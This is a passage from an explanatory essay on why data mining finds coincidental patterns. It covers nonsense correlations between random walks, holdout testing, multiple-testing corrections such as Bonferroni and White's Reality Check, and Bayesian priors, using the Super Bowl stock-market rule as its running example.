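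The proof counts every possible string as equally likely, which is a strange assumption about real data. Sales records and photographs usually compress well because the world that produces them has regularities. We therefore can't use the proof to work out what share of the correlations in, say, a hospital's database are spurious. Calude and Longo don't reject data mining, and they mention its many successful uses in science.

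### Series that wander

The search calculations treated each year as an independent draw, but Leinweber used the level of the S&P 500 at the end of each year. If the index ended last year at 400, it will probably end this year near 400. Butter production also changes gradually, so ten yearly values of either series contain much less information than ten independent draws.

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gave the classic example. From 1866 to 1911, the Church of England's share of marriages correlated at 0.9512 with the death rate. If the 46 years were independent observations, the standard deviation of r would be 1/√46, or 0.147. The observed value is more than six times that, and Yule put the odds against getting it by chance at many millions to one.

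Yule still considered the correlation nonsense. He imagined an enthusiast crediting the progress of science with both the fall in Church of England marriages and the fall in mortality, and remarked that with a little ingenuity one can rationalise nearly anything. He attributed the result to the test's assumption that each year's value is independent of the last, when in fact both series fell through most of the period. If two series each move in one direction for 46 years, their agreement is closer to one coin toss than to 46, because they match only in their overall direction.

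Yule illustrated this with two smooth waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle, their correlation is zero. But if our records cover only a short part of the cycle, each wave looks like a nearly straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 or −1 and rarely close to the true value of zero.

Yule also ran experiments by hand. He wrote numbers from −9 to 9 on 300 cardboard discs and drew them from a bag, replacing each one after it was drawn. The running total of ten draws formed one series, and the running total of another ten formed a second, unrelated series. Statisticians call a running total of independent random steps a random walk. Yule calculated the correlation for 600 such pairs. In a separate experiment, he used series in which the steps themselves were correlated, so that a rise tended to follow a rise.

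| Ten values in each series | Unrelated pairs with r beyond ±0.8 |
|---|---|
| Independent draws (from theory) | 0.5% |
| Random walks | 12% |
| Walks with correlated steps | 58% |

The butter's correlation of 0.87 would have a 1 in 840 chance of arising by accident if the ten values were independent. But among Yule's pairs of random walks, 12% had correlations beyond 0.8 and about 3% beyond 0.9. If the S&P 500 and the series on the CD-ROM behaved like random walks, Leinweber may have needed only a few dozen tries to find a match this close.

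Economists kept correlating levels anyway. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, complained that respected journals were full of this practice even though every textbook warned against it. They simulated independent random walks of 50 steps and used between one and five of them to explain another, with 100 simulations for each number of features. Because the walks were independent, a 5% test should have found a relation in about five of every 100 simulations. They then repeated the simulations using the changes from one step to the next.

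| Unrelated features | Levels: test finds a relation | Levels: average adjusted R² | Changes: test finds a relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

Adjusted R² corrects for the number of features, so its average should be about zero here. The average was indeed close to zero on the changes, never exceeding 0.012. On the levels, however, five irrelevant features would typically "explain" more than half of the variation.

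### Why a longer record may not help

Yule believed his correlation would disappear if we could observe the two quantities for much longer. But the correlation r between the levels of two independent random walks doesn't converge to a fixed value as the walks get longer. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved that its standard deviation tends to nearly 0.5 (*Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, 2017). *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) gives the corresponding variance as 0.240522.

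In simulations with 10,000 steps, Ernst and colleagues found that the middle 95% of correlations ranged from −0.83 to 0.83. For 10,000 independent observations, the range would be about −0.02 to 0.02.

The reason is that a random walk looks much the same at any scale. A walk of 10,000 steps, shrunk to the size of a 100-step walk, has the same sort of long swings, and shrinking it doesn't affect r. For n independent observations of unrelated, normally distributed quantities, the variance of r is 1/(n − 1), which matches the random walks' 0.24 when n is about five. The correlation between the levels of two random walks, however long, is therefore about as unreliable as one based on five independent pairs.

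These correlations are still coincidences, even though a single correlation between the levels of two independent random walks doesn't tend to shrink as the record gets longer. The correlation in one stretch doesn't help predict the correlation in the next, which is as likely to have the opposite sign as the same one. Over many separate stretches, the average correlation goes to zero.

Standard tests make the problem worse because the correlation needed for significance shrinks as the record grows. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, studied coefficients that use only the order of the values, which also have this problem. With 2,000 observations, the usual test for one of these, Spearman's rho, treats any coefficient beyond ±0.044 as significant, but the coefficient's standard deviation between independent random walks is about 0.47. The probability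 of a false alarm therefore approaches 100% as the walks get longer.

Kendall's tau, another coefficient of this kind, has a variance of 0.108 in their results, less than half that of r. But tau is also less variable than r by nearly the same factor when the observations are independent, so it is just as unreliable once we allow for its scale.

Not every persistent series is a random walk. Some get pulled back towards an average, like the temperature of a heated house. Suppose each value keeps a fraction φ of the previous value's distance from the average and adds a fresh random step. For two unrelated series with the same φ, an approximation that Granger and Newbold quote implies an effective number of observations of

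$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\phi^2}{1+\phi^2}$$

With φ = 0.9, 50 observations carry about as much information as five independent ones, and 500 carry as much as about 52, so a longer record does help here. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (Douissi, Ernst and Viens, 2025) confirms that for a continuous-time version of such series, the correlation settles at its true value in the long run. But with only 50 values, it can be hard to tell a series with φ = 0.9 from a random walk.

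If two unrelated quantities both grow at a steady average rate, the correlation between their levels gets closer to 1 as the record lengthens. One may seem to predict the other while both trends last, but the date alone would predict it just as well.

### Correlating the changes instead

The usual remedy is to take differences, which means replacing each value with its change since the previous one. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a fresh random step, so the differences are independent random steps and the ordinary formulas work again. The false alarm rate in Granger and Newbold's simulations therefore dropped from 76–96% to 2–10%.

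Here is a small invented example, with the membership of a village choir and the price of a bus pass in the nearest city.

| Year | Choir members | Change | Bus pass (dollars) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 50 | |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 54 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 | 60 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 65 | 5 |
| 5 | 19 | 3 | 69 | 4 |
| 6 | 20 | 1 | 75 | 6 |

The correlation between the levels is 0.99 because both columns go up every year. The correlation between the changes is exactly zero, so the fare was no more likely to rise faster than usual in years when the choir grew faster than usual. If singers drove up fares, we would expect the changes to be at least somewhat correlated.

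Granger and Newbold cite a real case nearly as extreme. A 1971 study by D. K. Sheppard explained British consumption from 1947 to 1962 using the money stock and a measure of spending. The adjusted R² was 0.99 when the regression used levels and −0.03 when it used changes.

Granger and Newbold acknowledge that taking differences doesn't completely solve the problem. When they added independent noise to their random walks, the test on the changes still gave false alarms about twice as often as it should have. Series like those in the last row of Yule's table, whose changes are themselves persistent, need further treatment. Differencing can also hide a real relation, since an effect that builds over decades may barely show in any one year's change. Granger and Newbold suggest fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

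Differencing also doesn't correct for searching through many series. Among 1,000 unrelated series of yearly changes over 50 years, the best match will still have a correlation of about 0.5 with the target. The Super Bowl rule never depended on drift, because it forecasts whether the market will rise or fall during the year, which is already a change.

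## Can testing on new data expose a coincidence?

New data will expose a coincidence if there are enough of them and nobody used them to find the pattern. An accidental pattern does no better on fresh cases than a rule with no connection to the outcome, so the forecaster doesn't need to judge whether football or butter could affect the outcome. If there are no fresh cases, statisticians can correct for the number of patterns tried. These methods are the best argument for doing without a prior, and they work well unless data are scarce or nobody recorded the search.

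### Holding data back

The simplest method is to score the chosen rule once on a holdout, a set of rows set aside before the search. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this score is a valid estimate of accuracy because the rule is independent of the held-out rows.

If a rule's true accuracy is p, its score on n independent held-out rows has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rule no better than a coin toss, tested on 1,000 rows, this is 1.6 percentage points, so the score will nearly always fall between 47% and 53%. If the same rule scored 70% on the training data by fitting coincidences, the drop will be obvious.

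Many exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors trade like shares, follow an index designed using past prices, so their returns after launch test the index on new data. Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, cite a study of all the ETFs launched in the US from 1993 to 2014. The strategies behind them had average excess returns of about 5% a year before launch and about 0% afterwards. Bailey and López de Prado point out that this is what we'd expect if designers tried many versions of an index and kept the best, though competition from other investors could also explain some of the drop.

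With only 50 rows, holding some back for testing leaves few for training. Cross-validation eases this problem by using every row for both. We could divide the 50 rows into five groups of ten, train the model on four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. The average of the five scores estimates how well the method works on new data.

Cross-validation is easy to do wrongly. Suppose Freedman had used all 100 rows to pick his 15 best-looking columns of noise, and had then cross-validated only the final regression. The test rows in each round would already have influenced the choice of columns, so the scores would have been too high. To avoid this, he would have had to choose the columns again in each round, using only that round's training rows. With yearly records, a model trained on share prices for 1986 and 1988 can estimate the level in 1987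 without being able to forecast. Forecasters therefore usually train models on earlier years and test them on later ones.

### Correcting for the number of tries

A forecaster with no data to set aside can make the test harder to pass. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance level, here 5%, by the number of rules tried, m. The chance that at least one of m useless rules passes is then at most the sum of their separate chances, which is m × 0.05/m, or 5%, even if the rules overlap.

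Koppett's perfect record had a 1 in 462 chance of arising by accident. With a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, it is significant only if he considered at most 23 rules.

The correction is strict enough to reject many real patterns along with the false ones. With 1,000 candidates, each needs a p-value below 0.00005, where the p-value is the probability that an unrelated rule would do at least as well. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted patterns that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/m, and accepts the first k patterns. If the tests are independent, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%.

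For example, suppose three of ten candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.014, and the other seven have p-values above 0.05. Bonferroni requires 0.005 and accepts only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first three are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, so it accepts all three. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a scientist who will follow up each result and can tolerate a few false positives. It is less suitable for an investor who plans to bet everything on the single best rule.

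### Resampling the whole search

Bonferroni is also too pessimistic when candidates overlap, as the 24 versions of the Super Bowl rule do. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, deals with this by resampling the best result of the entire search:

1. For each model k, calculate its average advantage over a simple benchmark during the test period, f̄_k. Note the largest of these averages.
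2. Make an artificial history by drawing days at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. Use the same days for every model, so that models with similar forecasts stay similar. If neighbouring days are related, draw them in blocks.
3. Calculate each model's average advantage in the artificial history, f̄*_k, and subtract f̄_k. This removes any advantage the model really had and leaves only noise. Note the largest difference.
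4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.

The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which

$$\max_k\left(\bar f^{*}_k-\bar f_k\right)\;\ge\;\max_k \bar f_k$$

White tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500. He took 29 indicators of the kind traders calculate from past prices and fitted a model using each of the 3,654 possible sets of three. The best model forecast the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of 758 days, compared with 50.8% for a benchmark that used only the average past return. If this had been the only model he tried, its p-value would have been 0.0036. The Reality Check gave 0.204, so a search this large would produce a result this good about a fifth of the time even if every model were useless.

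A Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.0036 by 3,654 and get 13, which is too large to be a probability. Testing about 63 independent models would raise a p-value of 0.0036 to 0.204. White's 3,654 overlapping models were therefore about as likely to produce a result this strong by chance as 63 independent ones.

### The best of 100 useless strategies

Suppose a firm tests K independent trading strategies, none of which has any skill. We scale the results so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Bailey and López de Prado give this approximation for the expected best result:

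$$E[\max] \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)+\gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ke}\right)$$

Here Z⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For K = 100, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. The best of 100 useless strategies should therefore score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. A single useless strategy would do this well only about 0.6% of the time.

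Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio. This is the strategy's average return in excess of a riskless investment's, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Over ten years, a useless strategy's measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√10, or 0.32, so the best of 100 such strategies should have a ratio of about 0.8. Over five years, the standard deviation is 0.45, and the best of 45 should have a ratio of about 1. This fits the advice of Bailey, Borwein and colleagues to try no more than 45 variations of a strategy on five years of daily data.

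*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes comparing a strategy's performance with this expected best result instead of with zero. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that the strategy's true average return is positive, after allowing for the number of tries, the length of the record, and returns that don't follow a normal distribution.

If a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years, that ratio is √10, or 3.16, standard deviations above zero. If the firm tried no other strategies, the probability is above 99.9%. If this was the best of 100 strategies, its ratio is only 3.16 − 2.53 = 0.63 standard deviations above the expected best, and the probability falls to about 74%.

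Bailey and López de Prado also claim that three independent tries are enough to bring this strategy below the usual 95% standard. They seem to assume that the Sharpe ratios of the strategies tried vary much more than they would from ten years of noise. If noise were the only source of variation, the same calculation would require about nine tries. The probability that at least one of m useless strategies reaches a Sharpe ratio of 1 doesn't exceed 5% until m is about 65. The size of the correction therefore depends on assumptions about the strategies as well as on how many were tried.

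### How high should the threshold be in finance?

Financial economists have proposed hundreds of factors, characteristics meant to explain why some shares earn more than others. They usually test a factor with a t-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error, and accept the factor if this ratio exceeds about 2. In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) argue that after so much data mining a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

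A draft paper quoted in the blogger himaginary's *…そして期待リターンのクロスセクション* (2014) counts at least 316 factors that researchers have tested. If all 316 were useless, we would expect about 14 to have t-statistics beyond 2 in either direction, but fewer than one beyond 3. The true number of factors tested is larger, since researchers rarely publish the ones that failed.

Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, are much less pessimistic. They studied 156 portfolios based on published predictors and estimated that correcting for publication bias lowers returns by only 12%. They argue that the correction is small because returns vary too much across predictors to be explained by noise found by data mining. Among predictors that can survive journal review, they find that a t-statistic threshold of 1.8 is enough.

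Bailey and López de Prado point to a 2020 study by Hou, Xue and Zhang, which retested 452 published patterns after removing the smallest companies. Of these, 65% failed, with t-statistics below 1.96. This doesn't show that 65% were coincidences, because some patterns may be real but confined to small companies.

The threshold should depend on how many of the candidates are real. If reviewers have already rejected most of the implausible ones, the threshold can be lower without raising the share of false discoveries. Someone searching a CD-ROM of farm statistics can't rely on Chen and Zimmermann's threshold of 1.8, because nobody has screened those candidates.

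### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives a fair score the first time it is used. In practice, analysts look at the score, change the model and test it again, and each score gives them some information about chance patterns in the held-out data. If they had listed all the models in advance, they could correct for the number tested. Dwork and colleagues point out that this correction doesn't work when the choice of each new model depends on earlier scores.

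They demonstrated the problem with pure noise. The training set and the held-out set each had 10,000 rows, with 10,000 random features and a label decided by coin toss. Their simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01, or one standard deviation, from zero in each. About 16% of features pass in a given direction in one set, so about 2 × 0.16 × 0.16, or 5%, pass in both, which is about 500 features.

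The analyst then combined 500 of these features in a vote to predict the label. Each had only a tiny accidental correlation with the label in the held-out set, but together they raised the accuracy on that set to 63%, the same as on the training set. On new data, the accuracy was 50%. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have solved the problem.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. When the analyst asks for a score, the algorithm compares the training score with the held-out score. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out rows. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. In the experiment, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting, and the analyst could still build a good classifier when the researchers planted 20 useful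 features among the noise features.

An analyst can ask Thresholdout a huge number of questions, but its protection runs out after a limited number of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives this limit as roughly the square of the number of held-out rows. Thresholdout also works only if everyone uses it to access the held-out data. Economists already know what share prices did in the 1990s, so those years are no longer a clean test for a rule invented today.

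### Tries that nobody counted

Every correction for search requires knowing what was searched. White describes a swindle in which a newsletter publisher tells half the readers that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The publisher sends the next issue only to the readers who got the correct forecast, and splits them in half the same way. If there are 1,024 readers at the start, one will get ten correct forecasts in a row. That reader can't calculate a Bonferroni correction without knowing about the other 1,023.

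Honest researchers leave out the same information. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues observe that authors typically don't report how many variations they tried. Even a full record may not give a clear number. Bailey and López de Prado give the example of buying shares on one fixed day of the month and selling on another, which allows 435 pairs of days, many of which overlap. *Backtesting*, a paper on adjusting Sharpe ratios for multiple tests, acknowledges that users must judge the number of tests and choose a significance level and a correction method.

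### Sixty years of football

For some rules, there isn't enough new data. Suppose someone claims that a rule is right 75% of the time, and a rule with no connection to the outcome would be right 60% of the time. These are close to the figures for the Super Bowl rule after 50 years. We want no more than a 5% chance of accepting a useless rule and an 80% chance of accepting one that really is right 75% of the time. The required number of yearly observations is approximately

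$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.60\times0.40}+0.842\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}}{0.75-0.60}\right)^2\approx 61$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the 5% and 80% requirements expressed in standard deviations. A fan who started counting with the 1978 game would have enough results in 2038. If the rule were the best of 100 candidates, a Bonferroni correction would raise the number of years needed to about 174. Testing a single rule that was right 65% of the time instead of 75% would take about 583 years.

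A bad enough failure takes less time to recognise. The Super Bowl rule has been right in 19 of the 37 years since 1988. A rule with a true accuracy of 75% would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time. We can therefore reject the claim of 75% accuracy without any theory of football or finance, although we didn't have enough data to do so in 1990.

### Where an assumption has to enter

If someone fixes a rule in advance and tests it on many independent new cases, the result shows whether the rule beats the base rate in cases of that kind, no matter how absurd the rule is or how they found it. But the result applies to other cases only if they resemble the ones tested. A shortcut, such as identifying cows by the grass behind them, passes a test on data from the same source but may fail on other data.

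White's method also assumes that the process behind the data is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Mathematical Investor's *The Problem With Financial Oracles* compares learning from a changing market to learning to recognise cats from a collection to which someone has started adding dogs labelled as cats.

The article criticises a start-up for claiming that no one can test for stationarity using a single finite record. It argues that the tests work if the record is representative, which researchers have to assume based on their knowledge of the subject. But this concedes part of the start-up's point, since the record alone can't show that it is representative.

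When data are scarce, a forecaster also has to act on a pattern or ignore it before any test can settle whether it is a coincidence. Readers of Koppett's column in 1978 had to assume something about how likely football was to predict share prices, whether they traded on the rule or ignored it.

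## How does a prior stop a model from believing a coincidence?

If a pattern's prior probability is low enough, a run of luck can't make it probable. After the first 22 Super Bowls, someone who had started with a 50% prior that the football rule worked would have been almost certain of it. With a prior of one in 10,000, equally correct reasoning from the same record would have raised the probability to only about 2%.

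### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses. If one has a probability of 20% and its only rival 80%, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that a pattern is real, H₀ the hypothesis that it is a coincidence, and D the data. Bayes' theorem is then

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_0\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_0)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}$$

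The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the data. The middle fraction is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under H₁ than under H₀. The last fraction is the prior odds. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

*Presidential Address* (Harvey, 2017) explains why the prior matters with three experiments from a 1962 letter by the statistician Leonard Savage. A musicologist claims she can tell Mozart's scores from Haydn's, a woman claims she can tell whether the milk went into the cup before the tea, and a man in a bar claims that alcohol lets him predict coin tosses. Each is right ten times out of ten, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by guessing. Harvey already believed the musicologist, and the evidence persuades him about the tea, but he attributes the coin tosses to luck.

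Harvey tries odds of 99 to 1 against the man in the bar being clairvoyant, and admits that this understates his doubt. If the man claims to be right every time, ten correct guesses multiply the odds in his favour by 1,024, so 99 to 1 against becomes about 10 to 1 in favour. (Harvey's own probability that the man was just lucky, between 33% and 66%, is higher than these odds imply because he estimates the strength of the evidence from the p-value alone.) To keep the probability of clairvoyance below 1% after ten correct guesses, we would have to start at about 100,000 to 1 against.

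### The odds on the Super Bowl rule

For the Super Bowl, let H₁ be that the rule is right 90% of the time and H₀ that it agrees with the market only by chance, about 60% of the time. In the first 22 years, old-NFL teams won 15 times and the market rose 17 times, so the chance rate of agreement is (15 × 17 + 7 × 5)/22², or 0.60.

If the years are independent, each correct forecast multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. One miss therefore cancels about three and a half hits. For 20 hits and two misses, the Bayes factor is

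$$1.5^{20}\times 0.25^{2}\approx 208$$

If the evidence multiplies the odds by 208, prior odds of 1 to 1 become 208 to 1, a probability of 99.5%, while prior odds of 1 to 10,000 become 0.0208 to 1, a probability of about 2%.

From 1989 to 2025 the rule had 19 hits and 18 misses. The Bayes factor for these years is 1.5¹⁹ × 0.25¹⁸, or about 3 in 100 million. Multiplying it by the factor for the earlier years gives about 7 in a million for the whole record. Even someone who started at 50–50 odds should now give the 90% claim about one chance in 150,000.

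These figures depend on the accuracy we assume under H₁.

| Accuracy if the rule works | Bayes factor, 1967–1988 | Bayes factor, 1989–2025 | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.8 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 34 | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 208 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 95% | 153 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The 90% claim gets nearly the largest factor possible for the first 22 years. The maximum is 210, for an accuracy of 20/22, or 91%. Choosing 90% after seeing the results therefore exaggerates the evidence for the rule. If we instead treat every accuracy from 60% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, the factor is about 80. The factor also depends on the chance hypothesis. If that hypothesis is that the market rises in 77% of years whoever wins, the factor for the 90% claim is 161.

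The modest claim in the top row, that the rule is right 65% of the time, is harder for a sceptic to reject because the record after 59 years slightly favours it. Unlike the strong claim, which the data have refuted, it is improbable only because of the prior. Whether it is true matters little in practice, because forecasting a rise every year has been right 75% of the time.

A strong prior can also keep an investor from trusting a rule that works. If the rule had been right 90% of the time, the odds in its favor would have grown by about 25% in a typical year, and an investor who started at 1 to 10,000 would have needed about 41 years to reach even odds.

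### Where do the low prior odds come from?

One reason to doubt the rule is that it has no known mechanism. Company profits and interest rates affect share prices in ways that economists roughly understand, but the winner of a football game has no obvious effect on either. Without a mechanism, we also can't say which should predict the other. *Exploring a market curiosity* reports that share prices in January, before the game, predicted impressively well whether an old-NFL team would win, yet few people would conclude from this that investors affect the result.

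Another reason is that many equally arbitrary rules share whatever probability we give to rules of this kind. Suppose we allow a 1% chance that exactly one sporting event forecasts the market, and we can think of 50 candidate events. Each event gives two rules, because either result could be the one that predicts a rise. That makes 100 rules, and if nothing favours one over another, each has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

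The 1% and the 50 are guesses, but even someone who started with odds ten times higher would have put the rule's probability at about 17% in 1989, still far too low to believe the rule.

A third reason is that investors should exploit a predictable gain until it disappears, as Chinco, Neuhierl and Weber note in *Estimating the Anomaly Base Rate* (2019). If everyone knew that shares would rise after an old-NFL win, people would buy as soon as the game ended, until prices were too high for later buyers to profit. This lowers the prior odds for any well-known way of beating the market, even one with a sensible mechanism. But it applies to profits more than to accuracy. If prices jumped the morning after the game and stayed there, the rule could still forecast the year's direction correctly, but people who bought after the jump wouldn't profit.

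Prior odds can also come from the record of similar claims. Chinco and colleagues used the performance of 85 published predictors to estimate how often research methods in finance turn up real ones. They started with a strategy that used every predictor with a forecast return above 1% a month, then dropped those whose forecasts were implausibly strong given the estimated base rate. The remaining predictors earned a net excess return of 0.74% a month, and the dropped ones earned 0.18%. The dropped predictors had looked good on their own records, so the base rate added useful information.

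### Sharing one unit of belief

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of rules tried, acts much like a prior that splits a fixed amount of belief among them. The two can be close, as in the case of Koppett's perfect record over 11 years. Suppose he had considered 23 rules. We give a probability of one half to the hypothesis that none of them works, and split the other half equally among 23 hypotheses, each saying that a particular rule is always right. The prior odds of each rule, relative to the hypothesis that none works, are then 1 to 23.

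A perfect record had a 1 in 462 chance of arising by luck, so it multiplies the prior odds by 462. If the football rule is the only one with a perfect record, its posterior odds are 462/23, or about 20 to 1, which leaves a 4.7% probability that the record was luck. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value of 1/462 by 23 and gets 5.0%. The two percentages mean different things, but doubling the number of rules doubles the Bonferroni figure and halves the posterior odds.

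Westfall, Johnson and Utts (1997), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Bonferroni Adjustment*, found that the Bonferroni correction is consistent with a prior in which the probability that every candidate is useless stays the same, at one half for example, however many candidates there are. A one-half chance that at least one candidate works is generous when the candidates are rules based on football results. Someone who sees only a 1% chance that any sporting rule works should demand much stronger evidence than the correction requires.

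Harvey gives an example of what happens if we forget to divide the prior probability among all the strategies we test. He told a research assistant to sort stocks by the letters of their ticker symbols and find the best strategy of buying some letters and betting against others. The winner had a t-statistic of 3.23, above the threshold of 3 that he and his colleagues had proposed for new factors. A t-statistic this large can multiply the odds by at most e^(3.23²/2), or about 184. If we had given this strategy prior odds of 1 to 99, we could end up giving it a probability as high as 65%.

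But the assistant had 25,280 versions to choose from, counting the different periods, weightings and trading schedules. Even if we assume a probability of one half that one of them works, each starts at odds of 1 to 25,280. The winner's probability of working then ends up below 1%.

Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, point out that adding more candidate features doesn't change the Bayes factor between two fixed models. The correction for the number of candidates therefore has to come from the prior, as Harold Jeffreys recognised in 1939 when he wrote about "correcting for selection".

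A prior that looks neutral can fail to stop a model from believing a coincidence. Suppose we have 100 candidate features and treat every combination of them as equally probable. Each feature then has a prior probability of one half, so we assume that about 50 of them matter, give or take five. Scott and Berger's alternative gives each *number* of features the same total probability and divides it equally among the combinations of that size. A model with no features then starts out 30 times as probable as a model with one particular feature when there are 30 candidates, and 60 times as probable when there are 60.

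One comparison of the two priors used simulated data with ten real features and 1, 10, 40 or 90 columns of noise. With the equal-combinations prior, the model accepted 0, 2, 5 and 10 of the noise columns, respectively. With the alternative, it accepted 0, 1, 0 and 0, but it also lost some of the real features. One feature of moderate strength had a 96% probability of belonging in the model when there was one noise column, and only 22% when there were 90. A prior that keeps out coincidences will also keep out weak real patterns, unless there are enough data to tell them apart.

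Statisticians still disagree about how sceptical these default priors should be. Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez (2026) compared several in *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework* and concluded that many recommended priors set the expected number of real features too high to correct adequately for the number of candidates.

A typical genetics study might compare 20 diseases with 100,000 genes, which makes two million tests, according to the lecture slides *Bayesian Multiplicity Control*. The slides report that almost all such studies failed to replicate from 1997 to 2007. *Resolving conflicts between statistical methods by probability combination* (2011) reports that a large British consortium guessed in 2007 that the prior probability of a link between a genetic marker and a disease was between one in a million and one in 10,000. Even with a Bayes factor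 of 208 in its favor, such a link would have a probability of only 0.02% to 2%.

Sharing prior belief among the hypotheses also works when the tests overlap, a case where Bonferroni is too strict. *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses* (Chang and Berger, 2016) studies a signal that may be present in one of several channels that share background noise. If the noise is almost identical in every channel, the channel that differs from the rest must contain the signal. With three or more channels, the Bayesian calculation finds it almost every time, while a test that looks only for a large reading can miss it. With two channels, we can see that they differ but may not be able to tell which one has the signal.

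### Does a Bayesian need to count the tries?

Someone who fixes the candidate rules and their prior odds in advance doesn't need to correct further for the number of tests. The posterior odds on the football rule depend on its prior odds and its record. If Koppett had also checked the Kentucky Derby and found nothing, those posterior odds would stay the same, unless we thought the two rules were likely to be both true or both false.

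*Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* (Sjölander and Vansteelandt, 2019) argues that this is an advantage over frequentist methods, which judge a procedure by how often it would err over many repetitions. The paper discusses a study of 277 people in northern Sweden and their grandparents' food supply. The study's researchers split the sample into eight groups, by type of grandparent and the grandchild's sex, and found one significant association. Women whose paternal grandmothers had experienced a change in food supply early in life died of cardiovascular disease at 2.69 times the rate of other women, with a p-value of 0.04.

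The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objected that the researchers should have corrected for 24 tests, the original eight plus 16 follow-up tests. A Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to 0.32 for eight tests and to 0.96 for 24. Sjölander and Vansteelandt ask why we should stop at 24 instead of counting every test in the journal. They also point out that anyone could make a finding non-significant by running enough extra tests, even irrelevant ones.

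On their account, another test matters if its result is evidence for or against the hypothesis we care about. Men and women have similar physiology, so an effect on granddaughters alone would be surprising. The study found no significant effect of paternal grandmothers' food supply on grandsons, which should make us doubt the effect on granddaughters.

*Bamboozled by Bonferroni* (Mayo-Wilson, 2024) uses similar reasoning to object to priors that shrink automatically as the list of hypotheses grows. If a researcher testing a cancer drug starts wondering whether El Niño affects the stock market, she shouldn't become less confident in the drug. The objection is right, and it limits when hypotheses should share a total probability. Arbitrary sporting rules should share a small total because we have the same weak reason to believe each of them. The cancer drug has its own evidence, so it shouldn't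 have to share a total with the El Niño hypothesis.

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs*, reply that frequentists choose the set of tests based on the purpose of the analysis rather than arbitrarily. For example, a team screening thousands of associations to decide which to study next has to weigh the consequences of false leads. In their view, the Bonferroni correction is justified only when real effects are very rare and false positives are much worse than missed discoveries.

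The more serious frequentist objection is that real analysts often choose their hypotheses after looking at the data. Nobody wrote down prior odds for the football rule in 1966. Anyone who sets them now already knows about the 11 hits in a row and may find the rule more plausible because of them. Multiplying those inflated odds by the Bayes factor would count the same evidence twice.

Harvey describes how this happens in economics. A researcher expects one variable to predict an outcome and includes 19 others as controls. The first variable fails but the seventh works, so the researcher writes a new theory in which the seventh is the important one. The theory makes that variable's prior odds look respectable. Harvey concedes that some people might consider choosing the prior "the ultimate 'hack'", but he notes that sceptical readers can see a published prior and substitute their own. Lazic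 (2021) observes that frequentist corrections also leave analysts plenty of freedom.

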